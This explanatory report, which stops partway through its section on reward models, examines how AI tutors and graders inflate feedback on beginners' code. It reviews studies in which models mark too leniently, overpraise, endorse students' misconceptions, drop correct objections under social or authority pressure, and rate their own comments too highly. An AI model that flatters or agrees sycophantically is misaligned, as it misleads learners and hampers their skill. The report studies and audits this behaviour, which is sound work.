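# How inflated AI feedback affects skill development in programming learners

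## What is inflated feedback, and what does a beginner need from feedback?

Inflated feedback presents a learner's work or understanding as better than it is. Teachers have always given some of it, and people learning to program can now also get it from AI models (large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini). Beginners mostly use these models as code assistants, which write, explain or repair code on request, or as AI tutors, which are set up to teach, usually by giving hints instead of full solutions. Either can mark work too generously, overpraise it, or agree with a learner's mistake.

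It isn't obvious how much inflated feedback matters. A learner who hears that broken code is fine may stop working on it too early, but one who hears only about faults may give up programming. Researchers could settle the question by giving two groups of beginners feedback that differs only in how inflated it is, and later having them write programs without help, but they have hardly ever done this. Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes by analogy, from human teachers or from AI advice on matters other than code.

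### The feedback loop, and a function with a bug

In programming practice, learners write some code, run it, get feedback, and then revise or move on. The feedback may be an error message, an automatic test result, a teacher's comment or a reply from an AI model. Learners repeat these steps quickly. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), 215 students made 6,693 submissions, about 31 each.

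Suppose the exercise is to write a Python function, `largest(nums)`, that returns the largest number in a list. A beginner submits this:

```
def largest(nums):
    best = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The variable `best` holds the largest number seen so far, and the loop replaces it whenever it reaches a bigger one. Given [3, 7, 2], the function correctly returns 7. Given [-4, -1], it returns 0 instead of -1, because `best` starts at 0 and neither number is bigger.

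This is a familiar bug. Goshen College's *Homework review* has it almost line for line, and DePaul University's *A bad solution* objects to 0 here as a "magic number", an arbitrary value. The usual repair, which Runestone Academy's *Finding the Largest or Smallest Value* recommends to beginners, is to start from the first number in the list, with `best = nums[0]`. (That version crashes on an empty list, where the original returns 0. What the largest number in an empty list ought to be is something the exercise should settle.)

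A learner might write `best = 0` because of a slip or a misconception. A learner who knows about negative numbers but forgot them has made a slip. A misconception is a stable false belief about how code or a concept works. *McMining* (2025) gives the example of believing that Python's `range(n)` counts from 1 to n, when it counts from 0 to n - 1. Suppose this learner also has a misconception, and has written next to the code: "I start at 0 because 0 means nothing found yet, so the first number always replaces it." Python treats 0 as an ordinary number that is greater than -4, so a first number of -4 would not replace it.

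### Why a passing test does not prove the program correct

A test tries one input, and the program may be wrong on inputs that nobody tried. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) used an exercise very close to this one: fill a list with between 50 and 75 random numbers from 0 to 100, then find the largest. With those numbers, `best = 0` always gives the right answer. Widening the range to -100 to 100 would hardly help, since a list of 50 such numbers would be all negative less than once in a thousand trillion runs, so somebody has to think of testing an all-negative list.

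Beginners mostly don't choose tests that expose faults. In *How do students test software units?*, Bijlsma, Doorn and colleagues (2021) gave short functions to 31 first-year students who had never studied testing. One function, for finding the longest run of frosty days, had a wrong starting value (-1 instead of 0), making it similar to `largest`. Of the 22 students who gave a verdict on it, 11 called it correct, and only seven produced an input that exposed the fault. Most students relied on happy-path tests, which use ordinary inputs that are unlikely to cause problems. Bijlsma and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Edwards and Shams, in which students' tests ran through an average of 95.4% of the branches in the code but caught only 13.6% of the bugs in the class's programs.

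Working code doesn't prove that a student understands it. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021), about a third of 82 students got at least one of three questions about their own program wrong. Only 11 of the 82 programs failed the tests, so at least 16 or so of these students had working code that they couldn't fully explain.

### What feedback has to supply

Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, wrote that to improve, a learner needs an idea of the standard, a comparison of their present work with it, and some action that closes the gap. Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, framed much the same idea as questions about the goal, the progress so far and the next step. For `largest`, the goal is to return the right answer for every non-empty list, including lists with negative numbers. The gap is that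 it returns 0 for [-4, -1]. A useful next step is to check the value of `best` before the loop starts.

A pass on [3, 7, 2] gives the learner none of this and implies that there is no gap. A failing test alone shows the gap but little else, which seems to be too little for beginners. In the *Classroom Study*, plain-language hints were associated with higher completion rates and faster correct solutions, whereas failing test cases, even valid ones, did not reduce the number of further submissions. About a third of the AI-generated test cases were invalid. This is direct evidence about the form of programming feedback, but not about its inflation.

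The extra words in feedback should address the learner's specific problem. *Student Engagement with GenAI's Tutoring Feedback* (2025) distinguishes feedback on task rules, mistakes, concepts and how to proceed, along with prompts to reflect on one's own approach. The learner who forgot negative numbers only needs the mistake pointed out, while the learner who thinks 0 means "nothing" needs the concept explained.

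Sadler set out to explain why students often improve little even when teachers give them accurate judgments. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough, and a comparison between inflated and accurate feedback could find no difference simply because the accurate feedback wasn't useful.

### Five replies to the same code

An AI can inflate its feedback on `largest` in four ways, and each can occur without the others. The reactions given here are guesses at what a reasonable beginner would think and do. Nobody has measured them for this function.

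Lenient marking means giving a higher mark than the agreed standard supports. Suppose the course awards five of ten marks for correct results on every non-empty list, so this code can earn at most five, but the learner receives "9/10". The learner concludes that the function works and lost a mark for something trivial, perhaps its layout, and goes on to the next exercise. A "5/10" would at least have made the learner doubt the code, though Sadler's complaint about bare grades would still apply, because a learner can't work out from a number what to fix.

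"5/10. This is brilliant, you think like a real engineer!" has the correct mark and still misleads. It is inflated praise, praise stronger than the work deserves, whether or not the mark is right. The learner comes away pleased, a bit puzzled about the five missing marks, and quite possibly ready to shrug them off. How strong is too strong? Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, put it as a formula:

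excess praise = max(0, praise given - praise warranted)

The more a piece of work exceeds what one would expect of the person who made it, the more praise it warrants. A first-week student may therefore deserve praise for a loop that would earn a professional none. Experienced teachers disagree about how much praise is too much. When two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, judged which replies overpraised, their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

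Sycophantic agreement is when an AI model endorses a user's mistaken belief because the user holds it. Here the reply is "Exactly, 0 means nothing found yet, so the first number always replaces it." This probably does more lasting damage than a generous mark, because it confirms the mistaken rule that caused the bug. The learner goes on to write `smallest`, starts at 0 again, and gets 0 for [3, 7, 2]. On the random lists from the 2023 exercise, the new program would print 0 every time. That would be correct in nearly half the runs, because the list contains a 0, which would make the bug hard to debug.

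The word "because" in the definition matters, since a weak model might endorse the belief out of ignorance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by counting only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt contains no opinion. In the paper's example, a user claims that 18 - 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and agrees. This reply is both sycophantic agreement and inflated praise.

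A reply can be inflated even if everything in it is true. An AI tutor might say, "Your loop visits every number, the comparison is the right way round, and the names are clear," but leave out a fault that the learner needs to know about. The learner infers that there is no fault and moves on. Checking each sentence for errors won't reveal this withheld criticism, and the reply might even score well. *Howzat?* (2024), a study of hints for novices, distinguishes generic encouragement that would fit any code from specific remarks such as "Your loops are the correct structure", and treats the specific remarks as guidance. Leaving out a fault isn't inflation if the tutor is only choosing what order to teach things in, such as covering the starting value today and the empty list tomorrow.

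Corrective feedback identifies a fault or misconception and helps the learner repair it. A friendly example might be: "Your loop and your comparison both work, and [3, 7, 2] correctly gives 7. Now try [-4, -1] on paper. What is in `best` before the loop starts, and is either number larger?" The learner finds that `best` stays at 0 because 0 is larger than any negative number. They keep the working loop, change the one line that sets the starting value, and run both lists again. On the programming site Eolymp, a user whose variable `m` started at 0 was similarly told that the solution was almost there, then asked what happens if all the numbers are negative.

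### Warmth and accuracy

As that reply shows, feedback can be warm without being inflated. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education* (Agostini and Picasso, 2026) treats praise as one of four parts of well-formed feedback, along with critique, advice and clarification. Harsh feedback can also be wrong. The only factual claim in "Sloppy. `best` isn't a legal variable name. Start again." is false, and a learner who obeys throws away a sound loop.

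Beginners sometimes accept unfounded criticism. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025) showed first-year students feedback that GPT-4 Turbo, a model long since surpassed, had given on Python programs. Six of ten students accepted feedback that reported nonexistent problems in a correct program, and three of nine accepted feedback that named the wrong faults in a faulty one. Those who judged correctly had often run the code. The samples are tiny and the results concern spotting bad feedback, not learning from it, but they do come from programming students.

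In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of tone and content separately. Their 804 participants imagined a personal dispute in which other people thought they were at fault, then read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't, in a warm or a neutral style. Replies that took their side raised their belief that they were right by roughly 62%. Style made no significant difference. The study applies to programming only by analogy, but it suggests that a tutor can be friendly without misleading anyone.

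In practice, warmth is harder to separate from inaccuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that training five models to sound warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points where the user had stated a wrong belief. Training three of the models to be cold and direct gave results between 3 points worse and 13 points better. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) found that they could increase or decrease agreement and praise inside a model almost independently of each other. These findings are compatible, because ordinary training for warmth may change more than one behaviour even if each may have a separate control.

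### Three possible harms and how to measure them

Inflated feedback might slow learning, make learners overconfident, or reduce how much they practise.

A learner's assisted performance (how well they do a task while help is available) can differ greatly from their unaided skill (how well they later do a comparable task without help). Only the unaided attempt is evidence of what they learned. For example, a student with a code assistant may write a perfect `largest` function in two minutes, then a week later, without the assistant, write a `smallest` function that starts at 0 and so gives the wrong answer for a list of positive numbers.

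To find out whether inflated feedback affects unaided skill, researchers need a randomised trial. Chance decides who gets which feedback, so the groups are alike on average in everything else. Without randomisation, researchers may be comparing students who seek criticism with students who avoid it. Trials usually report an effect size in standard deviations, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If learners with accurate feedback average 66 on an unaided test, learners with inflated feedback average 60, and the standard deviation is 15, the effect of inflation is -6/15, or -0.4. With bell-shaped scores, the average learner in the inflated group would stand at about the 34th percentile of the other group. For scale, Hattie and Timperley take 0.40 as the typical size of an influence on school achievement.

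Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. The simplest measure of overconfidence is predicted score minus actual score. A learner who expects 8 out of 10 and gets 5 is overconfident by 3. A negative result, such as -2 for a learner who expects 4 and gets 6, means underconfidence. Averaging these results across learners can hide poor calibration, because +3 and -3 cancel to zero.

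Beginners can misjudge their own skills even without AI feedback. In the study by Bijlsma and colleagues, 79% of the students agreed that they test a program by systematically checking all possible inputs, although almost all the test sets they had just written were far from complete. Yet 93% also agreed that some input they hadn't discovered might break the program. A trial would have to show that inflated feedback adds to beginners' existing overconfidence.

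Practice seems the easiest of the three to measure, since one can count exercises, submissions or minutes, but the count is easy to misread. Praise could raise it by keeping a discouraged beginner from quitting. A low count can mean that a clear hint got the learner to a correct program sooner, but it can also mean that the learner stopped too early. The learner who got "9/10" for `largest` and moved on made only one submission, and never had to work out why [-4, -1] gives 0.

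## How generous is AI when it marks and comments on student code?

AI models mark some student code too generously and some too harshly. The same model can do both on different exams, and a short change to its instructions can move the average mark by a quarter of the total. Researchers have measured the accuracy of AI marks fairly well, because they can compare them with human marks. They know much less about how often written comments overpraise code or leave out its faults. The studies of code below are direct evidence about inflation, but they didn't measure its effect on students' learning.

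### Direction, size and the human baseline

The AI's error on a submission is its mark minus the human mark, so a positive error means the AI was more generous. The average of these errors, called the mean signed error or bias, shows whether the AI is generous or harsh overall. The mean absolute error averages their sizes, ignoring sign, so it shows how far the AI's marks typically are from the human marks. People disagree about marks too, so a sensible baseline is the average gap between two people who mark the same work independently.

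Suppose two people and an AI each mark five programs out of ten:

| Program | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Human average | AI | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | -2 |
| E | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7 | -2 |

The AI's mean absolute error is (3 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 2)/5 = 1.6 marks, twice the 0.8 marks by which the two people differ on average. Its mean signed error is 0 because the extra marks given to A and B equal the marks taken from D and E. Judged by the signed error alone, the AI looks perfectly fair, even though it marked program A leniently, giving a 5 for work worth 2.

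An AI's agreement with human markers doesn't prove that its marks are right. Human marks are only a proxy for the agreed standard, so if both markers are lenient, an AI that matches them will have a measured error of zero.

### One university, two exams

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used these measures on two practical exams from the same university. In the first, 570 students wrote computer-vision code for 35 marks. In the second, 1,038 students on an introductory AI course wrote machine-learning code for about 65 marks, including bonuses. Two people independently marked every submission. These tasks are much more advanced than `largest`, so the results may not apply exactly to a first programming course.

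The researchers tested 24 models. Seven were closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which run only on a company's own service, and 17 were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model received the question, the marking scheme, a reference solution and the student's code, but couldn't run the code. The researchers call their default prompt neutral, though it included the sentence "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant."

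On the first exam, the two human markers differed by 2.61 marks on average, and by 24.1 on one paper. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the human average by 1.64 marks, with a mean signed error of +0.01. This comparison slightly favours the AI, because the average of two markers is steadier than either one. Habibullah and colleagues therefore also compared the model with each marker separately, and found its marks were still closer to the individual markers' than theirs were to each other.

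Most of the other models marked this exam too harshly. With the neutral prompt, 13 of the 17 open-weight models gave lower marks on average than the human markers, and mean signed errors across all 17 ranged from -7.35 to +1.68. Six of the seven closed models were also harsh.

On the second exam, 15 of the 17 open-weight models over-marked, by 1.51 to 14.89 marks. Four of the seven closed models also over-marked. The human markers differed by 5.13 marks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a mean absolute error of 3.40 marks and over-marked by 1.18.

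The next table shows the mean signed errors of six models on both exams, using the neutral prompt and its lenient and strict versions.

| Model | Exam 1 (of 35): neutral | Lenient | Strict | Exam 2 (of about 65): neutral | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | -0.82 | +0.82 | -2.09 | +1.18 | +3.46 | -1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | -1.65 | +1.13 | -4.25 | +1.23 | +5.83 | -1.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | -4.45 | +1.00 | -6.81 | -1.95 | +7.94 | -3.61 |
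| Gemini Flash-Lite | -1.78 | +4.01 | -5.44 | +5.98 | +17.80 | -7.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | +0.51 | +3.38 | -2.52 | +9.52 | +15.29 | +3.25 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | -2.41 | +3.57 | -26.03 | +8.16 | +15.44 | -17.20 |

Habibullah and colleagues don't establish why so many models switched from harsh to generous. One possibility is that models tend towards middling marks. The human markers gave about 74% on average on the first exam and 46% on the second, so a model that gave everyone 60% would look harsh on the first and generous on the second. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and dated model, came close to this on a subset of the students. It averaged 57% on the first exam, where it barely distinguished one student from another, and 62% on the second.

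Essay marking shows a similar pattern, although it applies to code only by analogy. In the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published in May 2026, three leading models marked 761 psychology essays. On average, every model gave several points more than people did to essays that people had marked at 50 out of 100, and several points less to those marked at 75. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that models tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than human raters did. If code marking works the same way, the weakest programmers get the most inflated marks, whatever the class average is. Drift can't be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 under-marked both exams.

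### How instructions change the marks

The lenient prompt raised the average mark of every model that received it, on both exams. On the second exam, Gemini Flash-Lite went from about 6 marks above the human average to about 18 above, so a typical student got roughly 47 out of 65 when the human markers gave 30. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose by 17 marks, more than a quarter of the total. On the first exam, however, the prompt cancelled out most of GPT-5.4's harshness, which reduced its mean absolute error from 4.69 to 2.69. A company that tells its AI tutor to be encouraging might raise marks without meaning to, but Habibullah and colleagues didn't test that wording.

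Removing the reference solution also raised marks in all ten reported comparisons. Flash-Lite went from 1.78 marks below the human average to 3.30 above it on the first exam, and from 5.98 above to 12.16 above on the second. Presumably a model misses more faults when it has no correct answer to compare with. But a reference solution can also make marking too strict. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B often deducted marks for harmless differences from the solution, such as other variable names. Without the solution, its error on the first exam fell from 7.49 to 3.12.

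Telling a model to be strict can make it mark far too low. The strict prompt in the study called the model a harsh teaching assistant, told it to award the minimum defensible score for incomplete or buggy work, and forbade partial credit for any task that didn't run correctly. On the first exam, 14 of the 17 open-weight models then marked so low that they were off by more than 8 marks out of 35 on average. Three of them gave zero to at least nine students in ten. In one case, both human markers gave a student 12 out of 12 for a question and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 0, although the marks in its written explanation added up to 10.

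The two rules about withholding credit wrecked the marking, not the harsh tone. The marking was still wrecked when "fair" replaced "harsh" and the rules stayed, whereas the word "harsh" without the rules had little effect. The closed models also became harsher, but they kept grading. On the second exam, the strict prompt improved seven of the 17 open-weight models because it offset their over-marking. The mean absolute error of Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, fell from 10.64 to 5.42. But an instructor couldn't rely on the prompt to correct over-marking, since it had tripled that model's error on the first exam.

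Partial credit seems to matter in other set-ups as well. Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, compared several ways of marking Java programs, using models from early 2025 or before. They defined a measure called leniency:

leniency = average of (AI mark / maximum - human mark / maximum)

Leniency is the mean signed error as a fraction of the total marks available. It would be +1 if work that all deserved zero got full marks, and -1 if work that all deserved full marks got zero. Like the mean signed error, it hides errors that cancel out, so the five programs in the first table have a leniency of 0.

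On 80 exam submissions from an object-oriented programming course, an OpenAI model that saw the whole marking scheme at once was about 3 marks out of 35 too generous (a leniency score of +0.082). A grader that judged one point of the scheme at a time, answering only yes or no, was 11.5 marks too harsh (-0.329), even though its prompt asked it to be liberal. CodeJudge, an existing method that Pathak and colleagues ran without a marking scheme, gave each part of the program either full marks or none and was also too harsh (-0.233).

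Pathak and colleagues also tested models on 150 solutions to algorithm problems. When a group of models voted on each mark using a scheme written for the specific problem, their leniency was +0.005, compared with -0.098 with a generic scheme. Across both sets of programs, nine of the eleven results were negative. Some of this apparent harshness may come from the human markers, whom the researchers describe as relatively lenient on the Java exam.

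A leniency near zero doesn't guarantee good marking. With the whole scheme, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a leniency of -0.008 on the Java exam, closer to zero than the OpenAI model's, but its marks correlated less strongly with the human ones (0.84 against 0.91).

### Missed faults, invented faults and excess praise

Comments are harder to check than marks because someone has to list the faults in each program and see which ones the comment mentions. According to *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, most evaluations have covered only a few problems or participants.

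Some results are good. In *Partnering with AI* (2025), teachers rated 55 of 60 AI responses to student code correct and the other five partially correct. But these correctness ratings may not show whether the AI withheld criticism.

*The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) examined the AI comments that students had rated as poor. Twelve flagged something that wasn't an error, and seven reported no issue in code that was failing its tests. Those seven are clearly inflated feedback, whatever caused the mistake. The counts can't give an error rate, because students rated very few comments and could easily have missed an omission that no test exposed.

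Older models often missed faults in students' code and made false statements about it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Balse and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 explained the faults in 30 Python programs by beginners. Ten of the 30 explanations missed at least one fault, and 15 contained at least one false statement.

Chen and colleagues used 90 answers from an introductory Python course, each a student's attempt to explain in plain English what a piece of code does. They collected comments on these answers from o1, an older OpenAI model, and from nine teaching assistants. Three of the researchers rated the comments without knowing who or what had written them, on a scale that gave no points for undeserved praise or for overlooking the key problem. o1 averaged 8.50 out of 10, and the assistants' averages ranged from 5.97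 to 9.63.

One comment began "Super close!" and then questioned the student's use of the word "input". The student's real mistake was restating the code line by line instead of summarising it. The raters gave the comment 1 point out of 2 for acknowledging what the student understood and 0 for identifying the problem.

The scores suggest that o1 was no worse than a typical teaching assistant, but they don't measure how often it overpraised, because a comment could get 0 for acknowledgement either by overpraising an answer or by ignoring its good parts. The prompt also asked o1 to point out significant errors, and a student using a chatbot may not think to ask for that.

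Chen and colleagues also had o1 rate all the comments. It scored its own comments higher than the human raters did, and the assistants' comments lower. An AI judge used to check for inflated feedback may therefore rate AI feedback too highly.

Describing the student to a model can also change its balance of praise and criticism, at least for essays. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), Tan, Phalen and Demszky gave four older models the same 600 school essays with different descriptions of the student. Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism, while those described as low achievers got more disapproval and more comments on spelling and grammar. An AI tutor that keeps a profile of each programmer might have similar biases, but the essay results can't establish that. Mathew and colleagues, also studying essays,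 found that more praise tended to go with higher scores, so inflated praise and lenient marks may often occur together.

### When is AI marking inflated?

AI is most likely to inflate marks for code when someone asks for leniency or leaves out the reference solution, and perhaps when the work is weak. A strong model with a full marking scheme and a solution inflates marks little or not at all. Even on the second exam, where over-marking was common, Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks were too high by less than 2% of the total. Rules against partial credit tend to push marks too low.

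A learner who pastes a function into a chatbot and asks whether it's any good usually doesn't supply a marking scheme or a solution. Judging from the exam results, generous verdicts seem more likely in this case than in these exams, but the studies didn't test this. The studies also looked only at a model's first verdict, and a model that marks correctly at first may still change its verdict when the student objects.

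### How to audit a marking tool

An instructor can't judge a tool by its results elsewhere. Across the 17 open-weight models in the two-exam study, accuracy on one exam was unrelated to accuracy on the other. The tool needs a check on the course's own work, which could go like this:

1. Collect about 50 old submissions, remove the names, and make sure that plenty of them are weak. Add a few programs with known faults, such as `largest` starting at 0, and a few correct programs that solve the problem in an unusual way. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 marks, 50 submissions pin down the mean signed error to within about 0.8 marks either way. With 20 submissions the margin is about 1.3.

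2. Have two people mark everything independently, before they see the AI's marks. Record the average gap between them as the baseline. Then have them discuss the submissions on which they differed most, in case the marking scheme is unclear.

3. Run the tool with exactly the model, prompt and materials that it will use in the course, and then run it again. Flash-Lite gave identical marks in five repeated runs on the first exam, but on the second it did so for only 59% of the answers.

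4. Calculate the mean signed error and the mean absolute error, first for the totals and then for each question. On the first exam, Flash-Lite over-marked one question by 0.63 marks and under-marked another by 2.12, which the total concealed. Next, check the weak submissions separately. Use the first person's marks to pick them out and the second person's marks to judge the AI, because otherwise a mark that was low by chance will make the AI look generous.

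5. Read the comments. For each program, have a person list the important faults in advance, then count how many the AI missed, how many it invented, and how often it praised something that didn't deserve it. Don't leave this to an AI judge. If AI-generated test cases help to find the faults, check that the tests themselves are valid.

6. Change one thing at a time and mark the same work again. Remove the reference solution, ask the tool to be encouraging, or describe the student as struggling. If the marks move a lot, nobody should edit that part of the set-up without repeating the audit.

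7. If the marks are too high, add marked examples instead of forbidding partial credit. In the work of Habibullah and colleagues, two examples per question cut one model's over-marking on the second exam from 10.44 marks to 4.56. Extra training on about 3,900 human-marked answers brought five small models to within one mark of the human average, on both exams, in mean signed error. Test any repair on fresh submissions, repeat the audit for each new exam or model, and leave the final decision on marks that count to a person.

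## How often do AI tutors abandon a correct objection, and why?

An AI tutor may withdraw a correct objection when the learner pushes back. In a test from May 2026, two leading models did this, or something close to it, in about 14% of dialogues. On computer-science topics, when the student pleaded not to be told they were wrong, both models gave in about 20% of the time. Training on people's preferences is one likely cause. The computer-science results are direct evidence of how AI tutors respond to pressure from learners, but the students in the test were scripted. Most of the evidence about causes comes from other subjects.

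### Three ways to push back

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) presents EduFrameTrap, a test that puts three kinds of pressure on a tutor. In a context switch, the student defends a beginner's misconception with a fact from a more advanced setting. Under authority pressure, the student cites notes or a textbook. Under social pressure, the student asks the tutor to spare their feelings.

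A learner could use any of these to defend the misconception behind the bug in `largest`, that a starting value of 0 means nothing found yet. Here are some invented examples of what might follow the tutor's objection:

| Pressure | The learner's answer | A reply that gives way | A reply that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context switch | "But in C, a pointer set to 0 points to nothing. Doesn't that support what I said?" | "Good point! In that sense 0 does mean nothing, so your rule is right." | "That's true of pointers in C. Here `best` is a Python number, and 0 is larger than -4." |
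| Authority | "My notes say 0 means nothing found yet. Are my notes wrong?" | "If your notes say that, go with it for your course." | "Starting at 0 works when no number is negative, so your notes may be about lists like that. This exercise allows [-4, -1]." |
| Social | "Please don't tell me I'm wrong again. Can you just say it's basically right?" | "Don't worry, you've basically got it!" | "This catches a lot of people, and your loop is fine. The starting value still has to change, because [-4, -1] gives 0." |

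The learner's point about C is true, and the notes may be right about the lists they were meant to cover. A good tutor has to concede this without endorsing the rule that caused the bug. The reply in which the tutor gives in to social pressure is perhaps the hardest to catch, because the tutor drops the objection without making any definite claim about Python.

### What happened in EduFrameTrap

EduFrameTrap contains 360 misconceptions, 60 each from mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. One AI model wrote them and another checked them. Each misconception has nine dialogues, in which the scripted student states it at one of three levels of confidence, from "Maybe I'm wrong, but I think" to "I'm pretty sure", and follows up with one of the three kinds of pressure.

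Kasneci and Kasneci used 108 of the misconceptions to develop the test and reported results for the other 252. The tutors were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kasneci and Kasneci scored only the tutor's second reply, which came after the pressure. To pass, the reply had to correct the misconception as an introductory course would, but it could also express sympathy and mention special cases.

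Of 4,529 usable replies, 14.1% failed by endorsing the misconception or blurring the correction. The overall rates for GPT-5.2 (14.2%) and Claude (14.0%) were almost the same, but the models had different weaknesses:

| Failure rate | Context switch | Authority | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, all subjects | 7.7% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.2, computer science | 1.6% | 9.7% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all subjects | 17.9% | 15.3% | 8.9% |
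| Claude Sonnet 4.5, computer science | 11.1% | 15.1% | 19.8% |

GPT-5.2 seldom abandoned a correct objection in response to advanced jargon, especially in computer science, but it often did so in response to pleading. Claude showed the opposite pattern in most subjects. The exception was computer science, which accounted for 25 of Claude's 67 failures under social pressure, more than any other subject. Kasneci and Kasneci don't explain this exception. Each computer-science figure comes from about 126 replies, but these cover only 42 misconceptions, so a few unusual ones could have changed the rate substantially.

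The student's confidence made little consistent difference. Under authority and social pressure, GPT-5.2 failed about equally often at all three confidence levels. After a context switch, Claude failed most often with the tentative student (27.0%, against 12.3% and 14.3% at the higher levels). In computer science under social pressure, both models gave in more often to the most confident student than to the least confident (23 times against 13 in total), though that could be chance.

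### How solid is the 14%?

The headline figure depends heavily on which model judged the replies. The two models that acted as tutors, GPT-5.2 and Claude, also judged every reply. GPT-5.2 flagged 120 failures, none of them in its own replies, while Claude flagged 634.

The judges disagreed about 530 replies, or 11.7%. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all of these and called 520 of them failures, so about four-fifths of the failures they report are replies that one of the judges had passed. In computer science, the judges disagreed about 25 of GPT-5.2's replies under social pressure, which equals the number of failures behind its 19.8% failure rate. They disagreed about only two of Claude's, so Claude's 19.8% is more reliable.

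Agreement between the judges didn't guarantee a correct label either. The researchers checked 98 usable replies on which the judges had agreed, and changed 10 from a pass to a failure. If that proportion held for all the agreed replies, the true failure rate would be nearer 23% than 14%. But the two researchers made these decisions themselves, and outside teachers might have been more tolerant of a hedged or comforting reply.

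Kasneci and Kasneci also didn't measure how often the tutor failed without pressure from the student. They didn't score its first reply, and no scripted student asked a neutral follow-up question. Some of the failures may therefore be mistakes the tutor would have made anyway, with no correct objection to abandon. The paper also includes an instruction for the tutor not to "validate incorrect claims", but it's unclear whether the main results come from runs that used it. If they do, a chatbot without that instruction might do worse.

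The student's messages came from templates, and each dialogue stopped after the tutor's second reply. Real learners may argue longer or run the code. Kasneci and Kasneci describe the results as a warning sign to check before deployment. They didn't measure whether anyone kept a misconception or became overconfident as a result.

### Results from other models

Some older models backed down much more easily when challenged. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants questions from standard tests and then challenged their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

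A student's suggestion can also sway an AI before it has made any objection. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, sometimes adding a suggestion such as "Is it C?" The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% right without a suggestion. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points, to about 83%, when the student mentioned the right answer, and fell by up to 15 points, to about 53%, when the student mentioned only wrong ones. Arvin worries that such a tool would help strong students and hold back weak ones.

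Larger models were less easily swayed. The gap between the best and worst conditions was about 30 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 8 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1-nano switched to an answer the student had mentioned on 18.8% of questions, and GPT-4o on 4.4%, though some of these switches were to the right answer. Size was not the only factor, since GPT-4.1 was more easily swayed than the older GPT-4o. The models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't work through the problem in their replies, so a tutor that explains its answers might do better.

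*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and covers more models, but it isn't about tutoring. It tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and some models newer than those in EduFrameTrap, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models received 3,298 single messages in which a user made a false, contested or unverifiable claim. The share of replies that agreed when they should have challenged the user ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Because the rates vary so much, the 14% figure can't be generalized to all AI tutors.

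Inappropriate agreement also depended on how users wrote. Averaged over the 14 models, the rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it, so a learner might get more honest feedback by asking for objections. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. An AI tutor that remembers its students might also agree inappropriately more often, though these users and their profiles were synthetic.

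### How training can reward agreement

Companies turn a text-predicting model into an assistant partly by training it on people's choices, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the learner who thinks 0 means nothing, it could go wrong like this:

1. The model writes two replies to the learner's message. One agrees with the rule and the other corrects it.

2. A person picks the better reply. If this person doesn't know Python, or just likes the friendlier tone, the agreeing reply may win.

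3. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each reply a score, and the replies that people tend to prefer get higher scores.

4. The developers adjust the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If agreement tends to score higher than correction, the assistant agrees more.

Reward models commonly assume that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

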